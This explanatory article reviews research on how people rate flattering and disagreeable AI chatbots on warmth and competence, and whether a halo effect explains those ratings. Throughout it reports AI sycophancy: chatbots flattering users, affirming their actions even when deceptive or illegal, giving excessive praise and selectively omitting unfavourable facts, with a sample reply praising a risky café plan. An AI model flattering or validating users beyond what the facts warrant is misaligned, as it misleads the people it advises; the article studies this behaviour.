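# How people rate flattering and disagreeable AI on warmth and competence, and whether a halo effect explains it

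## Warmth, competence and sycophancy: the basic ideas

Psychologists sort many of the opinions people form about chatbots into warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly, sincere and well-intentioned a person or chatbot seems, and competence is how capable, knowledgeable and effective they seem. Both are impressions and don't measure how often a chatbot's answers are correct. Researchers have recently begun to study how the two ratings change when a chatbot flatters its users or argues with them, partly because they worry that people mistake an agreeable AI for a capable one. One suspected cause is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait raises ratings of another, even though the first carries no information about the second.

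Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to leave a steady job and put her savings into a café. Her brother calls the plan reckless, and she asks whether he is wrong. A flattering AI replies that the plan is brave, that she obviously has a gift for this and that her brother has never understood people with vision. A balanced AI explains what would have to go right and what she would lose if it didn't, and lets her decide. A challenging AI replies that her brother has a point, because she hasn't mentioned the rent or how many customers she expects. How kind and how capable would she think each AI is?

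Without data, several answers seem plausible. She might find the flattering AI warm but not very competent, and the challenging one competent but cold. Or she might decide that an AI that sees the merit of her plan must know something about cafés. She might also notice the flattery and rate the AI lower on both warmth and competence.

The flattering reply only mildly exaggerates what ordinary chatbots produce. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) opens with a user describing an idea for a paper on sycophantic AI to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which calls the idea a "strong, timely, and high-impact research topic".

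### Why intention and ability

The pairing of warmth and competence comes from the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues developed to explain how people see social groups. *A systematic literature review of the stereotype content model* (Luna Cortes, 2024), which covered 955 articles, describes it as the most widely used theory in research on stereotypes. The idea is that anyone who meets a stranger needs to know whether the stranger means well or ill (warmth) and is able to act on it (competence), since a hostile person is more dangerous if they are capable.

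Fiske and her colleagues also claimed that people judge warmth first. As Luna Cortes reports their argument, people have to decide whether someone is beneficial or harmful before it makes sense to ask how much benefit or harm that person could do. "First" could mean that people judge warmth earlier or that they give it more weight. The argument mainly supports the claim about timing, because people can ask about intentions first and still care more about ability.

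Later work complicated the claim by splitting warmth into sociability (being friendly and likeable) and morality (being honest and trustworthy). According to Luna Cortes, researchers found that morality matters more than either sociability or competence. The split makes flatterers hard to rate, because flattery is sociable but may not be honest. Raters could give the café flatterer opposite scores depending on whether they take "warm" to mean "friendly" or "honest".

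Studies divide traits between warmth and competence differently. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, asked people to rate an AI on 7-point scales, with "warm", "friendly" and "sincere" for warmth and "competent", "credible" and "knowledgeable" for competence. Their warmth score therefore combines sociability with sincerity, which is part of morality. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, asked one question about warmth and one about competence. Their instructions to the chatbot defined warmth as perceived intent toward others and listed trustworthiness under it. When people stop believing a flattering AI, its competence score falls on Yu and Rau's scale, even though Kadambi and colleagues' definition would count this as some loss of warmth.

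### From people to machines

A theory about people does not obviously apply to software. Researchers usually justify applying it by citing "computers are social actors", a line of research that Clifford Nass and his colleagues began in the 1990s. According to *Beyond the Machine* (Curșeu and Radu, 2026), its central claim is that people automatically ascribe attributes to technology the way they do to each other. Chatbots converse fluently, so they give people far more to base these attributions on than the computers of the 1990s did.

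Curșeu and Radu argue that if people treat AI as a social partner, they should judge it on the same dimensions they use for other social partners. They cite four experiments in which a human-like body made robots seem warmer but had no significant association with how competent they seemed, which at least suggests that people don't treat the two traits as one. Their own paper is theoretical, though, and offers propositions for others to test.

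*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) provides some evidence that the ratings measure something real. In its studies, people played games with AI co-players and rated them. The ratings helped to predict which co-player people preferred, even after controlling for the score they achieved with it. Oddly, people tended to favour a co-player less the more competent it seemed relative to another (an odds ratio of 0.81, where 1 would mean no relationship).

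Chatbots produce a different pattern. Kadambi and colleagues had 58 people converse with a chatbot whose warmth and competence were each set to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a 7-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by only 0.6. The comparison is fair because each manipulation changed the rating of its own trait by about the same amount, nearly 3 points. For chatbots, then, the claim that warmth matters more than competence looks doubtful, at least for trust. However, most of the participants were young, many were students, and the experiment did not test whether people judge warmth or competence first.

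A deeper doubt is what "intention" means for a chatbot. When the woman with the café plan says that her brother means well, she is making a claim about what he wants, and she could be wrong. It is much less clear what she would be claiming if she rated a chatbot "sincere". She might be describing its wording, judging the company that made it, or describing a character she half imagines. Competence ratings have less of this problem, because a tool can be good at its job without having intentions.

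Kadambi and colleagues' results give the doubt some support. Raising the chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal made it seem 1.3 points more human-like, while raising its competence had no significant effect on that rating. People also rated the chatbot as warmer when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history (4.4 against 3.8), but competence ratings did not differ significantly. Warmth ratings therefore seem hard to separate from how human the system appears and how personal the conversation is. They may still predict what people choose, whether or not they refer to a real motive, but concluding from a high score that people believe the AI has good intentions would take more evidence.

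### What counts as sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" also raises the problem of motives. In ordinary English, a sycophant praises powerful people insincerely for personal gain. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that recent AI research mostly leaves motive out of the definition. They too treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, on the grounds that researchers usually cannot observe intent.

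An AI is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or validates a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. To validate someone is to tell them that their feelings, actions or views are reasonable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, define sycophancy more briefly as "excessive agreement or flattery". Yu and Rau stress that validation is not a fault in itself. They sort replies into five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. They treat affirmative replies, which support the user to a limited and socially appropriate extent, as acceptable.

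An AI that abandons a correct factual answer because the user objects has plainly gone too far, but the line is harder to draw when no answer is known to be correct, as with whether to open a café. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Switching from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback scored highest. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference scored 0.21, close to neutral. Over 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so two researchers who share the concern may well have different behaviour in mind.

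Experimenters often avoid the question of when affirmation becomes excessive. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, use a working definition of sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. An AI built to that definition will affirm a sensible plan as readily as a foolish one. In their longest study, they addressed this by choosing topics where the user was considering, or had already done, something arguably unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

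A disagreeable AI is one that experimenters have instructed to challenge or criticise the user. The name is slightly misleading, because in everyday speech "disagreeable" means unpleasant. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for chatbots that challenge people's political beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues call their AI "challenging" instead, and gave it the same instructions on tone as their flattering one. Yu and Rau used critical replies that are challenging in tone as well as content. Stance (whether the AI takes the user's side) and tone (how friendly its wording is) can vary separately, so a low warmth rating for a disagreeable AI could reflect either.

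### How a rating experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with a similar design. In one by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 American adults each described a personal situation they wanted advice on. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic or a neutral AI, without telling them which. Participants discussed the situation with the AI and then rated the support it had given them. Random assignment puts trusting people, lonely people and people with hard problems in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so a difference in average ratings that is too large for chance must come from the AI.

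Experimenters can create different versions of an AI without training separate models by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that the user does not see. Ibrahim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout, so that differences in the underlying model could not explain the results. One prompt made it sycophantic. Language models tend to affirm users by default, so the neutral version took two steps. The model drafted a reply without instructions on stance, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. For the challenging version, which appeared in their later studies, they added a hidden exchange in which a user tells the model to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. They then checked that the versions behaved as planned by analysing what the AIs wrote and by asking participants how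 validating or challenging they had found them. Researchers call the second test a manipulation check.

Other teams use prepared replies instead of live conversations. Yu and Rau showed people written conflict scenarios with replies that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted and three experts had reviewed. They kept 501 valid responses on personal conflicts and 502 on conflicts at work. Prepared replies give the experimenter tight control, since everyone at a given level reads the same text. However, participants judge advice about somebody else's quarrel, and flattery may be easier to see through when it is aimed at another person.

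To compare results across different scales, researchers convert a difference between two groups into an effect size, most often Cohen's d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. By convention a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one on esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths, with a d of 0.73. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 77% of the people who talked to the sycophantic AI gave it a higher score than the average score for the neutral one. For informational support, meaning practical advice and new perspectives, d was 0.07, too small to tell apart from chance. (These are ratings of support. They resemble warmth and competence without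 being the same thing.)

Differences in raw points can be misleading because they don't account for how widely people's answers vary. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues report differences of 0.37 and 0.19 points on 7-point scales. The effect sizes are almost identical (0.19 and 0.20, respectively) because answers on the first measure spread about twice as widely.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a d of 2.32, which is very large for psychology, when people rated how sycophantic two deliberately different chatbots were. This shows that the chatbots differed as intended and people could tell. The effect size describes only rated sycophancy, so it would be a mistake to expect differences that large in rated warmth or competence.

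Finally, a study needs ratings of an ordinary AI for comparison. If people rate a flattering AI 5.5 for competence on average and a disagreeable one 4.5, we can't tell from those two numbers alone whether flattery raised the rating or disagreement lowered it. If an ordinary AI scores 5.4, nearly all of the gap is a penalty for disagreement, whereas if it scores 4.6, nearly all of it is a reward for flattery. Rathje and colleagues included such a comparison. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, they randomly assigned people to a validating chatbot, a disagreeable one or one with no special prompt.

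Ordinary AI already tends to affirm users, so it is not a neutral baseline. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. Comparing a flattering AI with an ordinary one therefore shows the effect of making today's products more flattering, while the neutral AI used by Ibrahim and colleagues isolates the effect of affirmation itself. If more affirmation consistently raises a rating, or consistently lowers it, the same flattering AI will seem to have a smaller effect when compared with an ordinary AI than with a neutral one.

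## What a halo effect is and how to detect one

A flattering AI may get a higher competence score than a neutral one because of a halo effect, because people had good grounds for the higher score, or because the warmth and competence questions measured nearly the same thing. Psychologists had the same problem with ratings of people, and they took more than fifty years after noticing the halo effect to demonstrate it convincingly.

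### From officer ratings to trait lists

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect. *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (Thorndike, 1920) begins with a study in which raters scored employees of two large companies on traits such as intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. Men who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the others, and the correlation was about equally strong for every pair of traits Thorndike compared.

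Military ratings showed the same pattern. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, one judge in Thorndike's data rated 137 aviation cadets. His ratings of their intelligence correlated at 0.58 with his ratings of their leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. For three other raters, Thorndike reports an average correlation of 0.31 between ratings of physique and intelligence.

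Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even". Leadership may well require intelligence, but it is hard to see why a strong build should go with intelligence almost as closely. He concluded that the raters let a general good or bad feeling about each man influence every rating. He was probably right, but the correlations don't prove it, because ratings alone can't show how closely the traits were related in the cadets.

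Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, went further and changed a trait on purpose. Ninety students heard a list of words describing one person: intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious. Another 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". Students in both groups wrote a short sketch of the person, then chose the better-fitting word from each pair in a checklist of opposites.

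The single word affected some ratings much more than others. Of the students who heard "warm", 91% thought the person was generous, and the two groups disagreed sharply about whether the person was happy, humorous, popular or ruthless. But they gave similar answers about whether the person was honest, reliable, persistent and strong. Asch took this as evidence against a plain halo effect, since a general good feeling that raised every rating should have raised the honesty ratings too.

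His own explanation was that traits change each other's meaning. When he asked students for synonyms of "strong", those who had also heard that the person was kind, wise and honest offered words like "fearless" and "helpful", while those who had heard that the person was cruel, shrewd and unscrupulous offered "ruthless" and "overbearing". If he was right, a changed rating may mean that people interpreted the word on the questionnaire differently.

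"Warm" itself could change meaning. Asch put it in a list with vain, shrewd, unscrupulous, shallow and envious, and most students decided the warmth was insincere. One wrote that the person was warm "only when it worked in with his scheme". Flattery could easily provoke the same suspicion, so an experimenter who makes a chatbot's wording warmer can't assume people will think the chatbot means well.

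He also tested the list without "warm" or "cold" in it. Of the 56 students who heard this version, 23 later chose "warm" from the checklist, and those 23 students' other answers were almost identical to those of students who had heard the list with "warm" in it. People apparently infer warmth or coldness when they aren't told about it. A chatbot with neutral wording will therefore still leave some impression of warmth or coldness, which may differ from person to person.

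Later researchers often cited Asch's experiment as proof that warmth matters more than competence, though Asch had not claimed this. Nauts and colleagues (2014) repeated it online with 1,023 people and did not find that warmth mattered more. Descriptions of the warm person were more positive than descriptions of the cold one. But when people ranked the words on the warm list by how much each had shaped their impression, 55.3% put "intelligent" first and only 19.5% put "warm" first. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the list contained more words about ability than about warmth.

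Asch also didn't test whether warmth makes people seem more competent. Both groups had heard that the person was intelligent and skillful, so they had little left to infer about the person's competence.

### The warm and cold lecturer

People who read a list of words have to imagine a lot. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked whether a general impression could also change how people judge things they can see and hear for themselves.

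Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students a seven-minute video interview with a Belgian psychology lecturer who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. Each student saw one of two versions, in which he answered the same questions differently. In the warm version, he said that he encouraged class discussion and found it stimulating. In the cold version, he said that he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he couldn't otherwise trust students to do the reading.

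Students who saw the warm version liked him much better than those who saw the cold version (5.48 against 3.18 on an 8-point scale). Most of the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. The warm group was about evenly split on his accent, but the great majority of the cold group disliked it.

The instructor may have smiled more when he was being warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both. A group that small could have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected one as large as the one in the original ratings. Without sound, the students couldn't judge his accent, which may really have been softer in the warm interview.

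The students did not know what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson asked some of them whether liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most said it hadn't, and many kept denying it when the experimenters pressed them, some heatedly. Other students were asked whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these had made them like him less. This reversed cause and effect, because the experimenters had changed how likeable he was.

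If people rating chatbots are no better at this, we won't learn much by asking them whether a compliment affected their competence rating. The same doubt applies to the rankings that Nauts and colleagues collected, as they acknowledge.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo from a strong one. In the weak version, people who like someone guess favourably about traits they know little about, or interpret ambiguous traits favourably. In the strong version, liking changes their judgement even when they have enough information to judge the trait directly. The students could see the lecturer's face clearly, so the result supports the strong version.

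The participants did not rate the lecturer's competence, which would have been a poor test for a halo effect because a lecturer who distrusts his students and discourages discussion may really be a worse teacher. His views on homework could not have changed his face, so ratings of his appearance are a better test.

### The conditions for a halo

The lecturer experiment suggests a stricter definition of a halo effect than "a good general impression". Warmth has a halo effect on competence if an experimenter increases warmth alone and competence ratings rise, even though actual performance stays the same and warmth carries no information about it.

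Suppose two chatbots give the woman who wants to open a café the same estimate of her rent and the same list of things to find out, but one also greets her kindly and wishes her luck. People show a halo effect if they rate the friendly chatbot as more competent, since its good wishes presumably have nothing to do with skill at judging café plans.

If the friendly chatbot also tells her that her brother is wrong, its stance has changed along with its tone, and either could have raised the rating. The result would show that the combination makes a chatbot seem more competent, but not that warmth does.

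Or suppose the friendly chatbot asks a useful question about her lease that the other one doesn't. Its advice is now better, and people who rate it as more competent may simply be right. This can happen by accident when researchers instruct a live model to be friendlier, because the instruction may change the advice as well as the tone. Keeping the advice identical word for word avoids the problem. Kelley (1950) avoided it differently, in an experiment with a real instructor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before class, students received a note that described him as "very warm" in one version and "rather cold" in the other. Students with different notes then watched the same man teach the same class, so his behavior could not explain a difference in their ratings.

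It is harder to be sure that warmth carries no information about quality. If friendly chatbots usually gave better advice, rating a friendly one higher would be a reasonable inference instead of a bias. A researcher can make warmth uninformative within an experiment by assigning it independently of quality, but the participants don't know that. They rely on experience from outside the experiment, where people who were kind to them may also have taken more care to get things right. Relying on that experience leads them to misjudge this particular chatbot, but the inference may still be reasonable given what they know.

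A stronger test for a halo effect asks people to judge something they can observe directly, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the lecturer's looks. A chatbot's arithmetic would work if participants can check it. Advice about opening a café would not, because the person asking can't tell whether it is good until the café opens, and perhaps not even then. Most requests for advice are like this, so a halo in everyday chatbot use would usually be of the weak kind, in which people guess at a quality they cannot see.

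If the competence rating doesn't change, there is no sign of a halo. But one could still exist if the study was too small to detect it or if people didn't notice the difference in warmth.

When coldness lowers the competence rating under the same conditions, psychologists call it a horn effect. Researchers need a neutral comparison to tell it apart from a halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students graded an essay supposedly written by a woman. The students saw a photograph of an attractive author, a photograph of an unattractive author or no photograph. On a 9-point scale, a well-written essay averaged 6.7 with the attractive photograph, 6.6 with none and 5.9 with the unattractive one, so almost all of the difference between the two photographs was a penalty for being unattractive. With a badly written essay, the attractive photograph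 raised the average from 4.7 without a photograph to 5.2.

The experiment also models competence ratings better than the ratings of the lecturer's accent do, because the students could judge the author's work directly.

### Other ways to get the same ratings

Some traits really do go together. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people with pleasant personalities might be better looking on average, in which case accurate ratings of both would correlate without any bias. This could also partly explain the aviation cadets' ratings, since fitter cadets may have had more energy for their studies.

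A rater can reasonably infer one trait from another if the two are connected, or if the rater believes they are. Someone who has never seen a cadet take a test might estimate the cadet's intelligence from how well he leads. The estimate could be sensible on average and still be wrong about him. Similarly, people who think they are usually right may infer that a chatbot that agrees with them is competent.

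The questionnaire can also create a link between warmth and competence ratings if items on both scales, such as Yu and Rau's "sincere" and "credible", are partly about whether to believe someone. Suppose a flattering chatbot loses 1.5 points on "credible" because people doubt that it means what it says, while its scores for "competent" and "knowledgeable" don't change. The average of the three items would fall by 0.5, which would look like a lower opinion of the chatbot's ability when people had only stopped trusting its compliments. Reporting each item separately would reveal this.

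Finally, some people give high scores on every questionnaire and others give low ones. If a hundred people rate the same chatbot, the generous raters will score it high on both warmth and competence, and the strict raters will score it low on both. The two ratings will correlate even if nobody's opinion of its warmth affected their opinion of its competence. Questionnaires can reduce this effect by including negative items such as "unfriendly" or "disorganized", because a person who agrees with everything will then contradict themselves. Differences in strictness can't explain the correlations in the ratings of the 137 cadets, because a single judge rated them all and his strictness would have applied equally to each.

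A correlation between warmth and competence ratings is weak evidence of a halo effect because it has so many other possible explanations. Nisbett and Wilson add another, which works even if raters disagree about who is likeable or good-looking. A football player may like hearty men and admire a muscular build, while a drama student may like witty men and prefer a lean one. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likeability and looks will correlate, even though the students rate different people highly and neither rating has influenced the other.

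A halo can also exist without affecting the correlation between warmth and competence ratings. If a friendly greeting adds exactly one point to everyone's rating of a chatbot's competence, the average rises by one point, but the differences between raters stay the same, and so does the correlation with warmth. Only a comparison with people who did not see the greeting would reveal the extra point.

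Random assignment balances generous raters and people with unusual tastes across conditions, on average. It doesn't fix overlapping questionnaire items, and people can still infer competence from the warmth they see.

### Measuring how much carries over

Finding that warmth raises competence ratings leaves open how much it raises them. The transfer ratio puts a number on this:

transfer ratio = change in the rating of the trait that was not manipulated ÷ change in the rating of the trait that was

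A ratio of 0 means the other rating did not change, and a ratio of 1 means it changed as much as the rating the experimenter set out to change. A negative ratio means the two ratings moved in opposite directions.

An experiment that varies both warmth and competence can measure how much each one affects ratings of the other. Imagine four chatbots, one for each combination of cold or warm tone and poor or good answers. The average ratings below are invented and use a 7-point scale.

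| Chatbot | Rated warmth | Rated competence |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, poor answers | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Warm, poor answers | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Cold, good answers | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Warm, good answers | 5.4 | 5.1 |

Changing the tone from cold to warm raises rated warmth by 3.0 points, whether the answers are poor or good. It also raises rated competence by 0.8 points when the answers are poor and 0.4 when they are good, an average of 0.6. The transfer ratio from warmth to competence is 0.6 ÷ 3.0 = 0.2.

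Changing the answers from poor to good raises rated competence by 1.2 points for the cold chatbot and 0.8 for the warm one, an average of 1.0. Rated warmth rises by 0.4 points for both. The ratio of the warmth increase to the average competence increase is 0.4 ÷ 1.0 = 0.4.

Point for point, competence carried over twice as strongly as warmth. Warmth had the larger raw effect, adding 0.6 points to competence while competence added 0.4 to warmth, but the experimenter had changed warmth three times as much. The ratios correct for that difference.

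The averages also hide the fact that warmth helped the chatbot with poor answers twice as much as the one with good answers. A researcher who tested only good answers would have missed most of the effect.

We can calculate a rough ratio for the lecturer from effect sizes instead of points. Nisbett and Wilson's statistics imply a d of about 1.6 for liking and 0.9 for appearance, a ratio of about 0.55. The ratios for mannerisms and accent are a little under 0.5. These are large, given that the students all saw the same face. But liking is an overall verdict and the two interviews were extreme, so we shouldn't expect a friendlier tone alone to affect a chatbot's competence rating as much.

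The ratio is unreliable when the manipulation barely changed the trait it was supposed to change, because the denominator is then close to zero and small accidents in the data will produce enormous ratios. A high ratio also doesn't establish a halo unless the conditions hold. In the invented example, good answers made a chatbot seem warmer, but this may not be a halo, because people might reasonably think that a careful answer shows some concern for the person who asked.

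### When warmth counts against competence

Sometimes a good impression of someone's warmth lowers the rating of their competence, or the reverse. Psychologists call this the compensation effect. In *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005) had people form impressions of two individuals or two groups at once. In one version, the descriptions made one target very competent and the other very incompetent, and left the warmth of both ambiguous. Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009) report in *You want to appear competent?* that the competent target seemed colder, whereas a halo would have made it seem warmer. When Judd and colleagues varied warmth instead, the warmer target seemed less competent.

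Other people had rated the same behaviours on both traits beforehand, and the behaviours that made a good impression on one trait also made a slightly good impression on the other, which resembles a halo effect. The pattern reversed when people used the behaviours to compare two targets, so the descriptions themselves did not cause the reversal.

Kervyn and colleagues tested the effect further with 79 students, who read about a "Green" and a "Blue" group. For some students, one group was both warm and competent and the other was neither. For the rest, one group was competent but cold and the other was warm but incompetent. The students then rated each group's warmth and competence from −4 to 4. They gave the competent group 2.89 for competence when it was cold but 1.99 when it was warm, although it had done the same number of competent things. The warm group scored 3.07 for warmth when it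 was incompetent and 2.46 when it was competent. Kervyn and colleagues think that people expect a trade-off when they compare two groups, and judge the groups more extremely when they find one.

Researchers haven't entirely settled when to expect compensation and when to expect a halo. According to In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, people who judge an individual as warm tend to judge that person as competent too, but they make trade-offs when they think about whole groups. The experiments by Judd and colleagues fit this only partly, because they found compensation with pairs of individuals as well. Comparison seems to matter more than whether the targets are groups. Kervyn de Meerendré, Yzerbyt and Judd (2010), in *Compensation between warmth and competence*, add that the effect is specific to these two traits.

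If each person rates only one chatbot, a halo effect should make a friendlier version seem more competent. If people see a friendly and a cold chatbot side by side, the compensation effect should make the friendly one seem less competent, even when both give the same advice. The woman with the café plan might decide that the friendly one is nice but the cold one knows more about business.

Two studies could therefore disagree about whether friendliness raises a chatbot's competence rating simply because one asked each participant to rate a single chatbot and the other asked for a comparison. Someone who uses the same assistant every day is closer to the first situation. Compensation also may not carry over to chatbots at all, because researchers have mostly observed it among onlookers with no relationship to the people they were judging, whereas a chatbot's user is part of the conversation.

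A lower competence rating for a friendly chatbot would not be enough to show compensation, either. People who suspect that a chatbot is flattering them may rate it as less competent, but they should also find it less sincere. Under compensation, people would still think the chatbot means well but conclude that it isn't very competent.

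## Agreement, praise and friendly tone are different things

A test for a halo effect has to change warmth alone, but making an AI "sycophantic" or "disagreeable" usually changes several things at once. The flattering AI that called the café plan brave took the woman's side against her brother, praised her talent, sounded excited and didn't mention the rent. It could have done any one of these without the others.

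A reply can be friendly and still disagree: "I can tell how much you want this, and I'd love to see you open a café one day. But I think your brother is right about the money." A neutral reply can also tell her what she wants to hear: "The plan is viable. Local demand is growing, and your brother's objection does not account for this." Someone who judged sycophancy by tone would wrongly pick the first reply as the sycophantic one.

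### What goes into a sycophantic reply

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of the user's qualities, performance or work. "That is a brilliant insight" counts as praise, but "I understand why you feel that way" does not, because it validates a feeling without evaluating the person. The paper points out that an AI can praise people excessively while disagreeing with them, or agree with them without praising them.

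They also distinguish praise of the person ("You're brilliant") from praise of the effort or the result. Praise of the result is the hardest to separate from agreement. Telling the woman that she has made a strong case for the café implies that she is at least partly right, but an AI could call her brilliant and still advise her to keep her job.

Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who solves the same one. Vennemeyer and colleagues took this into account and found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies on moral reasoning, but in only 0.3% of its replies on chemistry. An experimenter who studies moral dilemmas may therefore get a lot of praise from a model without asking for any.

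An AI can also validate users without agreeing with them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) labelled the position each reply took, and counted replies that only validated the user's emotions as neither agreeing nor disagreeing. For example, an AI can tell the woman that her frustration with her brother makes sense without saying anything about the café.

An AI can also favour a user by choosing which facts to include. It could describe three local cafés that did well and omit the five that closed, while keeping a neutral tone and saying nothing false. Ye and colleagues class such omissions as an implicit form of sycophancy, and they note that Rathje and colleagues tested one-sided facts separately from validating language.

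"Disagreeable" also covers several behaviors. An AI that challenges its users may oppose their view, withhold praise, sound blunt and select facts that count against that view. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that politeness and warmth alone do not make a reply sycophantic. By the same reasoning, bluntness alone doesn't make a reply independent, since a curt AI can still give in to the user.

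### Crossing stance with tone

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied stance and tone separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for an average of about six minutes. They chose the topic because opinions on it were fairly evenly split in a pretest. The chatbot either adapted to the participant's view or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Each participant talked to one of the four resulting versions.

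The adapting chatbot was instructed to find out what the user thought of self-driving cars, then emphasise only the benefits if the user supported them and only the risks if the user was sceptical. The complimentary one was instructed to be warm and encouraging and to use phrases such as "That's an excellent point!". The neutral one had to sound professional and avoid emotion and praise. All four versions used the same background material on self-driving cars.

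Sun and Wang's sample conversations include both of the less familiar combinations. When a user who distrusted the cars brought up a Tesla crash, the complimentary, balanced chatbot said it totally understood the worry, then pointed out that most accidents involve human error. Another user was enthusiastic about the cars, and the neutral, adapting chatbot replied that "available data supports your observation" and listed advantages.

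After the conversation, participants rated on a 7-point scale whether the chatbot had seemed artificial, insincere or as if it was pretending in order to please them. Higher scores mean it seemed more authentic.

| | Complimentary tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the user's view | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Presented both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Adapting to the user lowered the chatbot's authenticity score by 0.48 points when its tone was complimentary and raised it by 0.38 when its tone was neutral. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of adapting depends on the tone. Averaged over the two tones, the adapting chatbot scores 3.82 and the balanced one 3.87, so stance appears not to matter.

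Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single pleasing signal without much thought, but become suspicious when agreement and compliments arrive together. Some participants' comments fit this. Twenty-six people who had talked to the complimentary, adapting chatbot were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man who had talked to the neutral, adapting chatbot thought it agreed with him because he had been making good points, not because of its programming.

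Suspicion of flattery can explain why compliments undermine agreement, but not why a neutral chatbot seemed less authentic when it was balanced. Perhaps a chatbot that keeps listing pros and cons in professional prose, whatever the user says, sounds as if it is reciting. One of the three authenticity questions asked whether the replies felt artificial, and people could answer yes without suspecting flattery.

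The evidence for the interaction is also fairly weak. If there were no interaction, chance would produce one at least this large about 3% of the time, and the interaction accounts for only about 2% of the variation in authenticity ratings. Judging by the standard errors Sun and Wang report, neither the drop for the complimentary chatbot nor the rise for the neutral one is clearly distinguishable from chance on its own, though they describe the drop as significant. The data give more support to the claim that tone changes the effect of adapting than to either the drop or the rise alone.

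### From authenticity to trust

Sun and Wang measured two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust covered how reliable, informed and expert the chatbot seemed, which makes it close to a competence rating. Affective trust covered emotional attachment, including whether people expected the chatbot to respond caringly to their concerns. Sun and Wang also asked whether people intended to keep using the chatbot.

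They then used mediation analysis to look for ways the chatbot's behaviour might affect trust through other ratings, such as authenticity. The analysis multiplies the behaviour's effect on one of these ratings by the strength of the relationship between that rating and trust. The product is called an indirect effect and is measured here in points on the trust scale.

One way the adapting chatbot affected people's responses was by lowering reactance, the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel someone is trying to control what they think. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the adapting chatbot and 2.75 with the balanced one. This reduction raised cognitive trust by 0.25 points and the intention to keep using the chatbot by 0.15, but had practically no effect on affective trust.

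Compliments raised social presence, the sense of being in contact with someone, from 3.56 to 4.10. That increase in turn raised cognitive trust by 0.16 points and affective trust by 0.27.

The remaining pathway, through authenticity, depended on whether the chatbot was complimentary or neutral. The indirect effect of adapting on cognitive trust was 0.16 points lower with the complimentary chatbot, and the differences for affective trust and intention to use were slightly smaller.

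Sun and Wang conclude that complimentary chatbots lose trust when they adapt to the user, while neutral ones gain it. That may be too strong, because they report the separate pathways, which have opposing effects, but not the average trust in each of the four versions. Adapting raised cognitive trust more through lower reactance (0.25) than the whole difference that tone made through authenticity (0.16). A complimentary chatbot could therefore seem less sincere when it adapts and still earn more trust overall.

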